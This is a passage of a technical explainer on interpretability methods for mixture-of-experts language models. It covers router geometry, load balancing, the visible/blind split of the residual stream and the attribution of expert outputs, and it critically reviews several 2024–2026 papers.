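# Interpreting mixture-of-experts transformers: the residual stream when only some parameters are active per token

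## Transformers, experts and the tools used to read them

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) transformer is a language model that uses only some of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, to process each token. Like other large language models, it splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each token from the ones before it. A dense transformer uses the same parameters for every token. Most or all layers of an MoE transformer contain parallel networks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token.

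MoE models are attractive because they need less compute to reach a given performance. In *OLMoE*, Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues (2024) trained a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters and an MoE model that stores 6.9 billion but uses 1.3 billion per token. The MoE model reached the dense model's final performance after about a third of the training tokens. The saving in training time was smaller, roughly a factor of two, because the larger model processes fewer tokens per second.

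Most strong open models, whose parameters anyone can download, are now mixture-of-experts (MoE) models. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) found in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that the top ten models with disclosed architectures on Artificial Analysis, a site that compares models, all used MoE. In *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, Hugging Face, which hosts many of these models, describes how leading Chinese developers almost unanimously moved to MoE within a year.

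Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to work out what it represents and how it produces its output. They developed most of their tools on dense models.

### The residual stream and the layers that write to it

For each token position a transformer keeps one vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, which starts as the token's embedding (a learned vector for that vocabulary item). Every layer adds something to this vector and none replaces it. The running total is the residual stream, and its length is the width of the model. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write one layer's effect as

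r(l+1) = r(l) + Δr_attn + Δr_ffn

where the first update comes from attention and the second from the feed-forward layer, which works on the stream after attention has added its part. At the end the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by an unembedding matrix, W_U. That gives one number, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit makes that token a likelier next word.

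Attention moves information between positions. At each position, the layer compares a query vector with the key vectors from the same and earlier positions, turns the results into weights, and adds a weighted average of the value vectors from those positions. In a dense transformer, attention is the only way one position can affect another.

The feed-forward layer works on each position separately. In the common SwiGLU form it takes x, a normalised copy of the stream, and computes

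h = Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x), then output = W_down h

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, and Swish(z) is z times the logistic function of z, which lies between 0 and 1. The entries of h are the neurons. Neuron j has a fixed output direction, column j of W_down, and it adds that direction to the stream in proportion to its activation h_j. In a dense model neuron j of a given layer has an activation for every token in every text, and a good deal of interpretability work rests on that fact without mentioning it.

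### The routed layer

An MoE layer replaces the feed-forward network with N smaller networks E_1 to E_N of the same kind, each with its own matrices and its own neurons. The router is usually one more matrix. It multiplies x and returns N router scores, one per expert. (Because this map is linear, some of the stream cannot affect the scores at all.) The software then keeps the k experts with the highest scores, turns their scores into gate weights g_i, and adds up the weighted outputs:

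y = Σ g_i E_i(x)

For each token, the gate weight is zero for every expert outside the top k, so the software does not run those experts. Their neurons have no activation for that token, rather than an activation of zero. The W_gate matrix inside each expert is unrelated to the gate weights, despite its name.

Models differ in how they convert scores to gate weights. Muennighoff and colleagues' OLMoE applies a softmax (which exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the total) over all the experts, then selects among them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a softmax over only the selected experts. *GLM-4.5* (2025), the report on a model family from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, specifies sigmoid gates, which pass each score through the logistic function separately.

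If a layer selects two of four experts with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1, the first method gives gate weights of 0.64 and 0.24, the second 0.73 and 0.27, and the third 0.88 and 0.73 unless the software rescales them. Only the second method's weights sum to one by construction. Under the first method, the size of the layer's output also depends on how far the selected experts' scores exceed the others.

In all these models, the router selects experts for each token. The alternative, expert choice, selects tokens for each expert, which balances the work perfectly but is awkward when a model generates text one token at a time. Muennighoff and colleagues found that expert choice trained about 20% faster but did worse on the tasks they report.

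OLMoE routes each token to 8 of 64 experts in each layer, which allows 4,426,165,368 combinations per layer. If routers chose at random, two tokens would share one of their eight experts on average. Real routers do not choose at random, but two tokens in the same layer may still have few experts in common.

Outside the experts, the model is dense. Every token goes through the same attention parameters, router and unembedding matrix, and its embedding comes from the same table. The residual stream has the same width whatever a token's route, and all experts write into that one space. By OpenAI's parameter counts, gpt-oss-20b has 19.12 billion feed-forward parameters, and each token uses 4 of 32 experts, or 2.39 billion. Attention adds 0.64 billion and the unembedding about 0.58 billion, which gives the published total of 3.61 billion active parameters. So about a third of the parameters active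 for a token in this model are the same for all tokens, and the other two thirds depend on the route.

Some models also have a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that the shared expert is meant to hold knowledge all tokens need, so that the routed experts need not each store a copy. But when Muennighoff and colleagues compared selecting 4 of 32 experts with selecting 3 of 31 plus a shared one, the shared version did slightly worse. It also allowed only 4,495 possible combinations of experts per layer, compared with 35,960. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) likewise found no measurable gain in quality, and inference was slower. Both experiments were at modest scale, though, and GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V2 do use shared experts.

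### Five open models

The five models below appear repeatedly in the interpretability literature. The figures for gpt-oss-20b, OLMoE-1B-7B and GLM-4.5-Air come from their developers. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the numbers of layers and experts, and *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) gives the exact sizes. The figures for DeepSeek-V2-Lite are second-hand, from the pruning paper and *Rewiring Experts on the Fly* (2025), which agree.

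| Model | MoE layers | Width | Routed experts per layer | Selected | Shared | Neurons per routed expert | Active / total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 2,048 | 128 | 8 | 0 | 768 | 3.3B / 30.5B |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24 | 2,880 | 32 | 4 | 0 | 2,880 | 3.6B / 20.9B |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 2,048 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 1,024 | 1.3B / 6.9B |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 45 | 4,096 | 128 | 8 | 1 | 1,408 | 12B / 106B |
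| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 2,048 | 64 | 6 | 2 | 1,408 | 2.4B / 15.7B |

GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V2-Lite each have one dense feed-forward layer in addition to the MoE layers in the table. Routing sparsity is the ratio of selected to routed experts, so a smaller value means sparser routing. It is 0.0625 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and GLM-4.5-Air, about 0.09 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and 0.125 in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE. One layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B therefore computes 6,144 of the 98,304 neurons it stores for any one token.

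The parameter counts are only roughly comparable because developers count different things. OpenAI counts the unembedding as active but not the embedding. The GLM-4.5 team leaves out both but counts an extra layer that helps the model predict several tokens ahead.

### Load balancing

The layer equation allows a router to send every token to the same few experts, and an unconstrained router tends to do so. An expert that gets more tokens early on gets more training, improves, and is then sent even more tokens. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without correcting for this, the first MoE layer initially sent every token to a single expert. A second expert later received some of the tokens, but the other experts stayed almost unused. Developers have two main remedies, and both have effects that remain in the finished model.

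The older remedy is an auxiliary loss, a penalty added to the ordinary training objective:

L_LB = N Σ f_i P_i

Here f_i is the fraction of a batch's tokens that went to expert i, and P_i is the share of probability the router gave it. With both normalised to sum to one, the penalty is 1 when all experts get equal shares and N when a single expert gets everything. Counting tokens is not differentiable, so the training signal reaches the router through P_i. In OLMoE, adding this loss with a weight of 0.01 lowered both training and validation loss.

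Batch size can affect how experts specialise. A small batch may hold text on only a few topics, and a penalty on uneven use then pushes the router to spread those topics over all the experts. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) suggest in *RouterInterp* that this is one reason experts may end up handling a mix of unrelated material. The Qwen3 developers computed this penalty over the global batch, pooling the counts of expert use from all the machines in the training run. They said they did this to encourage experts to specialise.

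Selection bias, the newer remedy, does without a penalty. Each expert has a number b_i, which the software adds to the expert's score when it picks the top k. During training the code lowers b_i for an expert with too many tokens and raises it for one with too few:

b_i ← b_i − η (L_i − L̄)

where L_i is the expert's load, L̄ the average load and η a small step size. *Function Over Form* (2026), which uses the method as a baseline, prints the rule with a plus sign, but a bias that adds to the score would then make a busy expert busier. In the standard version the gate weight comes from the score without the bias, so b_i affects which experts run and not how much each one counts.

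The GLM-4.5 team set the bias update rate to 0.001 for the first 15 trillion training tokens and to zero after that. They also kept a very weak auxiliary loss (weight 0.0001) to discourage imbalance within a single sequence. The biases stop changing when the update rate reaches zero, but they remain in the model, so anyone who infers the chosen experts from the raw router scores alone will sometimes get them wrong.

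Convenience can determine which remedy a model uses. In short runs, the Mellum2 team found that selection bias balanced expert use as well as the auxiliary loss did, or slightly better. They kept the loss anyway because the major open-source inference frameworks already supported the Qwen3 layout that goes with it.

### The interpretability tools

All of these tools work on activations, the vectors that a model computes on the way from input to output.

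A concept probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a concept from activations. The researcher collects activations from tokens with some property, such as being inside a LaTeX formula, and from tokens without it, then fits the classifier on part of the data and scores it on the rest. A good score shows that the activations contain the information in an easily readable form, but not that the model uses it. Herbst and colleagues use a stricter version, the k-sparse probe, which uses only k neurons (this k is unrelated to the number of experts). They choose the neurons whose average activation differs most between the two groups of tokens. If a probe on one neuron does nearly as well as a probe on many, that neuron is close to monosemantic, meaning it responds to a single concept.

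Most neurons in dense models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can fit five if neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. The features then interfere with one another, since an activation of 1 along one direction registers as 0.31 along its neighbours. This interference is tolerable if the features seldom occur together.

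A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network designed to undo superposition by rewriting an activation as a sum of a few learned directions from a large dictionary. In the version that Lasy and colleagues use, an encoder maps the activation x to a longer vector z and sets all but the largest few entries to zero. A decoder then rebuilds x from the remaining entries, and training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction. Ideally, each entry of z corresponds to one recognisable feature. Researchers must collect many activations and train a separate SAE for every layer they want to study.

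A transcoder has the same sparse bottleneck as an SAE, but it predicts a feed-forward layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing a single vector. It therefore approximates the layer's computation. Each entry has an input direction that activates it and an output direction that it adds to the prediction, so a researcher can trace a feature through the layer.

The logit lens multiplies a vector from the middle of the model by the unembedding matrix W_U, as if the model ended there, and lists the tokens with the highest logits. It needs no training, and applying it to the residual stream at each layer gives a rough picture of how the prediction forms.

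Direct logit attribution estimates how much one component's update raised or lowered the logit of a particular token. Without the final normalisation, the logit would split into one share per component, because the final stream is a sum of updates. The normalisation rescales every update by a factor that depends on the whole sum, so the method replaces it with a linear approximation around the actual final state. The shares then add up approximately to the logit.

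Probes and lenses only observe activations, while activation patching changes them to test their effect. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The researcher then copies one activation from the first run into the second and lets the second run continue. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the copied activation carried information that the model uses.

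Steering also changes activations, but the goal is to change the model's behaviour. The researcher adds a fixed vector to the residual stream while the model generates text. This vector is often the difference between average activations on two contrasting sets of examples. The researcher then checks whether the output shifts as intended, for instance towards politeness or refusal.

These methods are simpler to apply to dense models. A probe on neuron j can use every token in the dataset, and a transcoder imitates one fixed set of weights. A patch or steering vector changes the next layer's inputs but not the parameters that process them. In an MoE model, neuron j may not run on a given token, the layer applies different weights to different tokens, and an edit to the residual stream can change which experts process the token. Attention and the residual stream still work as they do in dense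 models, so some methods may need no correction. The question is which dense-model assumptions fail when the parameters depend on the token.

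## How the router reads the residual stream

The router's matrix R has one row per expert and one column per dimension of the stream. Expert i's score is the dot product of row R_i and the input x, so it depends only on the component of x along that row. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 rows and 2,048 dimensions, so a subspace of at least 1,920 dimensions is perpendicular to every row, and moving x within it leaves all 128 scores unchanged.

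### Splitting the input in two

Ye and colleagues used this fact to separate what can affect the scores from what cannot. They start with the singular value decomposition of the router matrix:

R = U Σ Vᵀ

The columns of V are perpendicular unit vectors in the model's D-dimensional space, and the diagonal entries of Σ, the singular values, give the strength of the router's response to each of them. Ye and colleagues keep only the columns with a non-zero singular value. There are at most N of these for N experts, and they span exactly the same space as the router's rows. The matrix P = VVᵀ then projects any vector onto that space, which gives

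x_vis = P x and x_blind = (I − P) x

Let R be the router's weight matrix and P the orthogonal projection onto the span of its rows. P splits a residual stream vector x into two perpendicular parts, the router-visible part Px and the router-blind part x_blind = x − Px. Every row of R already lies in that span, so RP = R and R x_blind = Rx − RPx = 0. P depends only on the router's weights, so the split needs no training or data.

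Suppose a model of width 3 has two experts, with router rows R_1 = (2, 5, 4) and R_2 = (6, 3, 0). The singular values of the router matrix are about 8.49 and 4.24, with directions (2, 2, 1)/3 and (−2, 1, 2)/3. The remaining direction, (1, −2, 2)/3, is perpendicular to both rows. The input x = (1, 1, 5) gets scores of 27 and 9. It splits into a visible part (0, 3, 3) and a blind part (1, −2, 2). The visible part alone gets the same scores as x, because the blind part scores 0 for both experts.

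Similar inputs must therefore get similar scores, but similar scores are weak evidence that the inputs are similar. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) compared all pairs of tokens from 16 web-text sequences in the middle layer of five MoE models. Pairs with close inputs had close scores, but so did some pairs with distant inputs. Two tokens routed to the same experts can thus give those experts very different vectors.

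### Normalisation and score differences

The router multiplies the stream after normalisation, as Wang and colleagues write it, so the guarantee that R x_blind = 0 applies to that normalised vector. Ye and colleagues leave out this step in their derivation and treat the scores as a linear function of the stream itself. The usual normalisation divides the stream by its root-mean-square size, which also depends on the blind part.

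If (1, 1, 5) in the example is the raw stream, its root-mean-square size is 3 and the normalised scores are 9 and 3. Making the blind part five times as long, with the visible part unchanged, turns the stream into (5, −7, 13). Its size rises to 9, and the scores fall to 3 and 1. Expert 1 still has the higher score, but the softmax gate weights go from 0.998 and 0.002 to 0.88 and 0.12. The blind part cannot reorder the scores, but it can change the gate weights by scaling all the scores up or down.

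In a model with selection biases, this rescaling can also change the route. Sigmoid gates turn scores of 9 and 3 into 0.9999 and 0.953, and scores of 3 and 1 into 0.953 and 0.731. If the layer selects one expert and load balancing has given expert 2 a bias of 0.1, expert 2 wins in the first case (1.053 against 0.9999) and expert 1 wins in the second (0.953 against 0.831). GLM-4.5-Air, which Ye and colleagues include in their tests, has both sigmoid gates and selection biases.

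Normalisation usually multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, so splitting the raw stream requires multiplying the columns of R by those scales before computing V.

Expert selection does not use everything in the visible part. Expert i outranks expert j when (R_i − R_j)·x is positive, so only differences between rows matter. Adding the same vector c to every row raises every score by c·x without changing their order. In *Evidence for Shared Routing Geometry and Dynamics in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, Labzin, Dzhalilov and colleagues (2026) remove this common component by subtracting the mean row from every row before they decompose the matrix. In all four models they studied, the reduced matrix selected exactly the same experts and left the model's loss unchanged.

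Subtracting the mean row removes at most one dimension, but that dimension can be a large one. In the example, the mean row is (4, 4, 2), and subtracting it leaves the rows (−2, 1, 2) and (2, −1, −2). Only the weaker of the two singular directions affects the choice between the experts, because the stronger one adds 18 to both scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves softmax gate weights unchanged but changes sigmoid gate weights, so the mean row should be kept for a model with sigmoid gates, such as GLM-4.5-Air.

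### Tests on six models

Ye and colleagues tested the five models in the table above and Granite-4-Tiny, a hybrid of transformer and Mamba2 layers, on about two million tokens of web text. Their probes always predict the single top-scoring expert.

They first measured, for each coordinate of the stream, the average size of its activation over about 500,000 tokens and the average size of the router's weights on it. The correlation between the two was about 0.6 on average, so routers tend to put their largest weights on coordinates that are already large. Over the layers they list, the correlation averages 0.76 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite but 0.43 in gpt-oss-20b, and it is 0.11 in one early layer of GLM-4.5-Air.

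A probe that used only the 2% of coordinates with the largest activations, about 40 in OLMoE, predicted the top expert with 31% to 78% accuracy, depending on the model and layer. With a random 2%, accuracy was 1% to 6%. Accuracy levelled off at the top 2% to 5% of coordinates. Ye and colleagues describe these coordinates as causally sufficient to drive routing, but a probe can only show that they predict it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B the probe was right for roughly half the tokens, so the other choices presumably depend on information it did not have. A direct test of sufficiency would set all the other coordinates to zero, run the router again and count how often it selects the same experts.

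They then trained probes on each part of the split, with these approximate accuracies across the six models:

| Probe input | Top expert in the same layer | Top expert in the next layer |
|---|---|---|
| Visible part | 99% | 35% |
| Blind part | 67% | 65–75% |

Ye and colleagues interpret this as a hand-off between layers. They suggest that the visible part is a control signal that matters for only one layer, while the blind part carries content that the experts transform into the next layer's control signal.

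The 99% result is almost guaranteed, because a linear probe on the visible part can use the router's own rows as its weights and repeat the router's calculation. It confirms that the probe trained properly and that the projection has no bug.

The 67% is more interesting because, apart from the rescaling described above, the blind part has no influence on the current choice. The probe must therefore be using correlations between the two parts. A feature can predict a token's route quite well without affecting it, so a correlation between a concept and routing is not enough to show that the concept influences routing.

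An accuracy of 35% for the next layer is well above chance, although Ye and colleagues say that the visible part holds almost no information about that layer. A uniform guess would be right less than 1% of the time among 128 experts and about 3% of the time among 32.

The comparison with the blind part is also uneven because the two parts differ so much in size. The visible part spans at most 128 of 2,048 dimensions (about 6%) in Qwen3-30B-A3B and at most 32 of 2,880 (about 1%) in gpt-oss-20b, and the blind part is the rest. A probe with 99% of the stream should outperform a probe with 1% of it, whatever the model is doing. The comparison therefore needs a control that uses a random subspace of the same rank as the router. If 32 random dimensions of gpt-oss-20b predicted the next expert about as well as the visible part does, the gap between the visible and blind parts would only reflect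 their sizes. Ye and colleagues do not report such a control. Their random baseline covers only the test with 2% of the coordinates.

The same objection applies to their probes for surface features. They probed both parts for the language of the text, the token's identity (among the 100 most common) and its position in the sequence. In all six models, the blind part carried more information about all three. The gap was widest in the middle layers and narrower in the earliest and last ones. They conclude that routing bypasses surface features through most of the network.

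Size alone could produce the gap, but it doesn't easily explain the change with depth, since the router matrix has the same shape in every layer. So the claim is probably at least partly right for the middle layers. Wang and colleagues saw a compatible pattern in gpt-oss-20b, where the first layer routed the word "apple" to many of the same experts in everyday text and in code, and the overlap shrank in later layers.

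### Does the router's signal rotate?

Ye and colleagues also compared each part with its counterpart one layer later. The cosine similarity settled between 0.75 and 0.90 for the blind parts and was much lower for the visible parts. They describe the control signal as rotating from layer to layer while content accumulates, and they build on this rotation to argue for studying whole sequences of experts.

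Differences between routers could explain at least some of this result, because every layer has its own router and so its own P. Suppose the stream did not change between two layers and the two routers' row spaces were unrelated. A random subspace of rank r captures about r/D of a vector's squared length, so the expected cosine similarity would be about r/D between the two visible parts and about 1 − r/D between the two blind parts. These values are 0.06 and 0.94 in Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 0.01 and 0.99 in gpt-oss-20b. An unchanged stream would therefore appear to have a rotating control signal and stable content. Nearly everything the next router reads would also lie in the current router's blind part, without any expert having put it there.

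Low similarity between visible parts is therefore good evidence that neighbouring routers read different directions, but much weaker evidence that the experts between them rewrite the signal.

Labzin and colleagues dealt explicitly with the differing directions in OLMoE, Phi-tiny-MoE, a Granite model and an IBM research model with a shared expert. They described each token's visible part by its coordinates along the router's singular directions, after removing the mean row. These coordinates are arbitrary up to a rotation, because rotating them and the router's weights together leaves every score the same. They used that freedom to align the layers with generalised Procrustes analysis, which finds one rotation (or reflection) per layer that brings the same tokens as close together as possible across layers.

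They then fitted a single linear map, shared by all layers, that predicts the next layer's aligned coordinates from the current ones. On held-out text, it explained 39% to 71% of the variance, depending on the model, compared with 3% to 22% without the alignment. Fitting a separate map for each pair of neighbouring layers raised the range only to 49% to 79%. The visible part of one layer evidently holds a fair amount of information about the visible part of the next, in a form that changes little from layer to layer.

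This does not contradict the 35% probe accuracy, because naming the exact top expert is harder than predicting a vector approximately. The rank of the representation matters for the same reason. When Labzin and colleagues kept only the two strongest router directions in OLMoE, the shared map explained 70% of the variance but recovered only 32% of the selected experts. With all 63 directions, it explained 49% and recovered 70%. The number of correct experts was still rising at full rank, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a very small part of the stream determines routing.

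They also ran a comparison close to the missing control for size. For each model, they compared the router's subspace with one of equal rank made from the stream's highest-variance directions. Predictions one layer ahead explained 79% to 86% of the variance in the high-variance subspace, but only 37% to 54% in the router's. The visible part therefore changes less predictably than another subspace of the same size.

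High-variance directions may well be the most stable ones in the stream, however, so a random subspace would be a fairer comparison. Labzin and colleagues report one only in a different experiment, on Granite, where they replaced what the routers read in layers 9 to 13 with coordinates carried forward by the shared map. The loss rose by 0.007, and by 0.15 when they did the same in a random subspace. This shows that random directions are a poor substitute for what the router reads. Whether the visible part predicts the next expert worse than random directions do, as the hand-off account implies, remains untested.

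The regularity across layers has limits too. Replacing the router inputs of ten consecutive Phi-tiny-MoE layers raised the loss by 0.30, and sharing router weights between layers badly damaged the models.

### Routers and experts learn from the same tokens

So far we have treated the router as a fixed matrix. How its rows get their directions also matters, because this determines whether the part of the residual stream the router reads is only used to select experts or whether the experts also compute with it. Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva (2026), in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts*, study this through the gradients that shape the weights in training.

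Expert i's score is R_i·x, so the gradient of the training loss L with respect to R_i is some number times x. Inside the expert, each row w of W_gate or W_up is also multiplied by x, so its gradient is some other number times the same x:

∂L/∂R_i = γ x and ∂L/∂w = δ x

Each token that reaches expert i therefore moves the expert's router row and input weights along the same line, though by different amounts and possibly in opposite directions. Over training, both become weighted sums of the inputs that expert i received. Ahrac and colleagues call this geometric coupling.

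Their argument also depends on tokens sent to other experts not changing R_i. This holds when the softmax covers only the selected experts, as in gpt-oss-20b. OLMoE's softmax covers all 64 experts, so every router row appears in the denominator of every gate weight and gets a small gradient from every token. The AdamW optimiser also complicates the argument because it rescales each coordinate separately. Ahrac and colleagues accept that the shared history then makes aligned weights likely but not guaranteed.

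If the coupling is real, an expert should respond more strongly to tokens that its router row scores highly. A test of this on OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and DeepSeek-V4-Flash used the last token of each of 1,000 Wikipedia titles. It compared each selected expert's router score with the lengths of the vectors W_gate x and W_up x, standardised within each layer and expert. In all three models, higher scores went with longer vectors. In OLMoE, the correlation was already present at the earliest checkpoint measured, after 5,000 training steps. It peaked by about 20,000 steps and then declined, but stayed positive.

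Comparing selected experts with unselected ones gives less clear results. The figures below show the difference in average length, measured in standard deviations, and the number of layers where that difference was positive.

| Model | W_gate x | W_up x |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | +0.47 (16 of 16 layers) | +0.29 (16 of 16) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | +0.17 (48 of 48) | −0.01 (13 of 48) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.01 (22 of 40) | +0.28 (39 of 40) |

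In the two larger models only one of the two matrices shows a clear effect, and it is not the same matrix.

Ahrac and colleagues ran a stronger test in OLMoE, one layer at a time. They fixed the router's usual choice of experts and gate weights, then deleted from each selected expert's input the component along that expert's router row. Later layers ran normally. As controls, they deleted components along 32 other directions per expert, all perpendicular to the router row and derived from the expert's input weights.

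In 15 of 16 layers, deleting the router direction raised the loss by 1.6 to 54 times as much as deleting the median control. In layer 13, the loss fell slightly. The ratios are large partly because most median controls barely changed the loss. At layer 12, where the ratio is 54, the loss rose by 0.089 for the router direction and 0.0016 for the median control. The router direction ranked first among the 33 directions only in layer 14, but it was in the top five in 14 of the 16 layers.

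One weakness is that the controls do not match the size of the deleted component. Ye and colleagues found that router weights in OLMoE are largest on coordinates with large activations, so the component along a router row may be a large part of the input. Deleting a large component would do more harm than deleting a small one, whatever its role in routing.

Even so, the experiment shows that experts use the router's direction, since the route could not change. "Control" is therefore a misleading name for the visible part. It selects the experts, but they also process it, so steering along it changes the computation even when the route stays fixed.

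Ahrac and colleagues also built a router directly from the coupling idea. Instead of learned rows, it uses a running average of the inputs each expert has received. It sends each token to the experts whose averages have the highest cosine similarity to it, adjusted by balancing biases. A model with about a billion parameters trained this way reached a perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) of 15.40, compared with 15.01 for learned rows with the same kind of biases. Averages can apparently do most of what a learned router does in this setting. They did worst on rare tokens and on tokens near the boundary between experts.

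### What load balancing does to the router's rows

The coupling argument depends on each router row learning mostly from its own expert's tokens. The auxiliary balancing loss interferes with this because it uses probabilities over all the experts, so every token gives every row a gradient along x.

To work out the effect of this pressure, Wang and colleagues write each token's input as μ + ξ, where μ is the average input and ξ is the token's deviation from it. For small scores the softmax is nearly linear, so expert i's probability is roughly 1/N + (s_i − s̄)/N, where s_i is its score and s̄ is the mean score. Over many tokens the deviations average to zero, leaving 1/N + (R_i·μ − m)/N, where m is the mean of R_i·μ over the experts. Every expert therefore gets an equal share only if R_i·μ is the same for all of them, in which case the direction that all tokens share adds the same amount to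 every score and doesn't affect selection.

The rows can meet this condition by having almost no component along μ, or by all having the same one. gpt-oss-20b, whose developers used an auxiliary loss, looks closer to the first case. Wang and colleagues found that the router's inputs for different tokens grow more alike with depth, but that after layer 11 its outputs do not. They also found that the router's rows are less aligned with the main shared direction than with the next two. They saw no such suppression of the shared direction in Trinity-Mini, a model balanced without the loss. The comparison is loose because Trinity-Mini's developers used a different optimiser, and because its router's inputs do not grow more alike with depth, so the router had less to suppress.

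Ahrac and colleagues ran a closer comparison, and their result resembles the second case. They trained two models of about a billion parameters from the same starting weights on about 50 billion tokens, one with the auxiliary loss and one with selection biases only. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router rows was 0.63, 0.63 and 0.57 with the loss, and 0.32, 0.18 and 0.13 without it. They conclude that the loss breaks the coupling by making the rows more similar.

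The measurement is clear, but it is less clear that the router lost much. Cosine similarity between raw rows includes their common component, which has no effect on which experts are selected. The two rows in the worked example have a cosine similarity of 0.60, but point in exactly opposite directions once their mean is subtracted. For rows of equal length, the rise in average similarity from 0.21 to 0.61 would shorten the typical difference between two rows by about 30%, though longer rows could offset this. Comparing the rows after subtracting their mean would settle the matter. Prediction was only slightly worse with the loss, with a training perplexity of 15.09 compared with 15.01 without it.

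The balancing loss may not be the main cause. It depends on the scores only through a softmax, so for each token its gradients on the N rows sum to zero, and under plain gradient descent it cannot move the mean row. AdamW's rescaling could break this cancellation. But the run with the auxiliary loss also used the router z-loss, which penalizes large scores. For any one token, the z-loss pushes all the rows in the same direction, which would produce a common component. A run with only the balancing loss would separate the two effects.

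OLMoE also counts against the claim that balancing breaks the coupling. Its developers trained it with the same two penalties, but of the three released models that Ahrac and colleagues measured, it shows the clearest difference between selected and unselected experts.

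## What the selected experts write back

An MoE layer's update to the residual stream is a sum of terms g_i E_i(x), one for each selected expert. We can call each term that expert's write. The size of a write depends on both the gate weight g_i and the size of the expert's output E_i(x), so gate weights, though easy to record, don't by themselves determine each expert's share of the sum.

Suppose a layer selects two experts with gate weights 0.7 and 0.3, and their outputs are (0.2, 0.1) and (−3, 1). The writes are (0.14, 0.07) and (−0.9, 0.3), with lengths of about 0.16 and 0.95. The write from the expert with the smaller gate weight is about six times as long as the other.

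### Measuring the size of a write

Herbst and colleagues point out that a selected expert can still output a vector close to zero. They therefore measure g_i‖E_i(x)‖, the length of the vector the expert adds to the residual stream, and use each expert's strongest writes to label it.

Gate weights are more misleading in some models than in others. In *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, Lo, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran every expert in a layer, selected or not, and compared the length of each expert's output vector with its router score. In Mixtral 8x7B, which selects 2 of 8 experts, the selected pair usually had the longest outputs. The relationship was weaker in DeepSeekMoE, which selects 6 of 64, and they found none in Grok-1. The main comparison used one short phrase, though longer texts supported the pattern.

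If experts with higher gate scores also tend to produce outputs with larger norms, the sizes of their writes are even more unequal than their gate weights, but ranking the experts by gate weight usually still gives the right order. If output norm and gate score are unrelated, as in Grok-1, the order can also be wrong.

Length also ignores direction, so it misses cancellation between experts. Writes of (−0.9, 0.3) and (0.9, −0.2) are both long, but they add up to only (0, 0.1). One way to account for this is to project each write onto the layer's whole update y:

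share_i = g_i E_i(x)·y / ‖y‖²

These shares always add up to one. In the first example, the expert with a gate weight of 0.7 has a share of −0.11, so it pushes slightly against the update, and the other expert has a share of 1.11.

Cancellation is probably a minor problem in some models. In every layer of DeepSeekMoE except the last, Lo and colleagues found that most pairs of experts had nearly perpendicular outputs, which can cancel each other only slightly.

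### From the write to the prediction

A long write may have little effect on the next token. Direct logit attribution can be applied to one expert at a time, and gives its contribution to the logit of token t:

A(i→t) = LN_linear(g_i E_i(x)) · W_U[:, t]

Here LN_linear is the linearised final normalisation, and W_U[:, t] is token t's column of the unembedding matrix.

Herbst and colleagues tested their labels for 30 OLMoE experts, ten in each of three layers. A language model wrote 20 test sentences per expert from the label alone. Each sentence had a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word that the expert should promote. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger is "the" and the target is "room". In most cases, the expert ranked in the top eight of its layer for its contribution to the target. On sentences written for other experts, the router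 left the expert out 80% of the time.

OLMoE selects only eight experts per layer, and the other 56 contribute zero. Any selected expert that raises the target's logit at all therefore ranks in the top eight, so ranking first is much stronger evidence that an expert matters than ranking in the top eight.

Herbst and colleagues call this causal attribution, but the method doesn't change any activations and only follows the direct path from the write to the logits. Later layers can also amplify the write, remove it, copy it to other positions, or route differently because of it.

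Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this last effect in *Understanding Cross-Layer Contributions to Mixture-of-Experts Routing in LLMs*. They split each router's input into the token embedding, the attention outputs and the outputs of earlier experts, then multiplied each piece by the router's rows. Only differences between experts' scores affect the choice, so they measured a piece's influence by how much its contribution to the scores varied across experts. In four models, MoE layers usually influenced later routers more than attention layers did, except in the first few layers. They traced the unusually strong influence of two MoE layers in OLMoE to two experts. Direct logit attribution would not count this influence on routing toward those experts' contributions.

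Linearising the normalisation causes another error. The simplest version, which Li, Zhang and colleagues use for router inputs, divides every piece by the root-mean-square size of the complete vector. The pieces then add up exactly to the normalised vector, but this leaves out any effect a write has by changing that size.

For example, suppose the final stream is (8, 6), one expert wrote (8, 0), and the target token's unembedding vector is (0, 1). The stream's root-mean-square size is 7.07, so the logit is 0.85, and the expert's share is zero. Without the expert's write, the stream would be (0, 6) and the logit 1.41, so the expert actually lowered the logit by 0.57. The error is small when a write is a small part of the stream.

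Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, score experts by probability instead:

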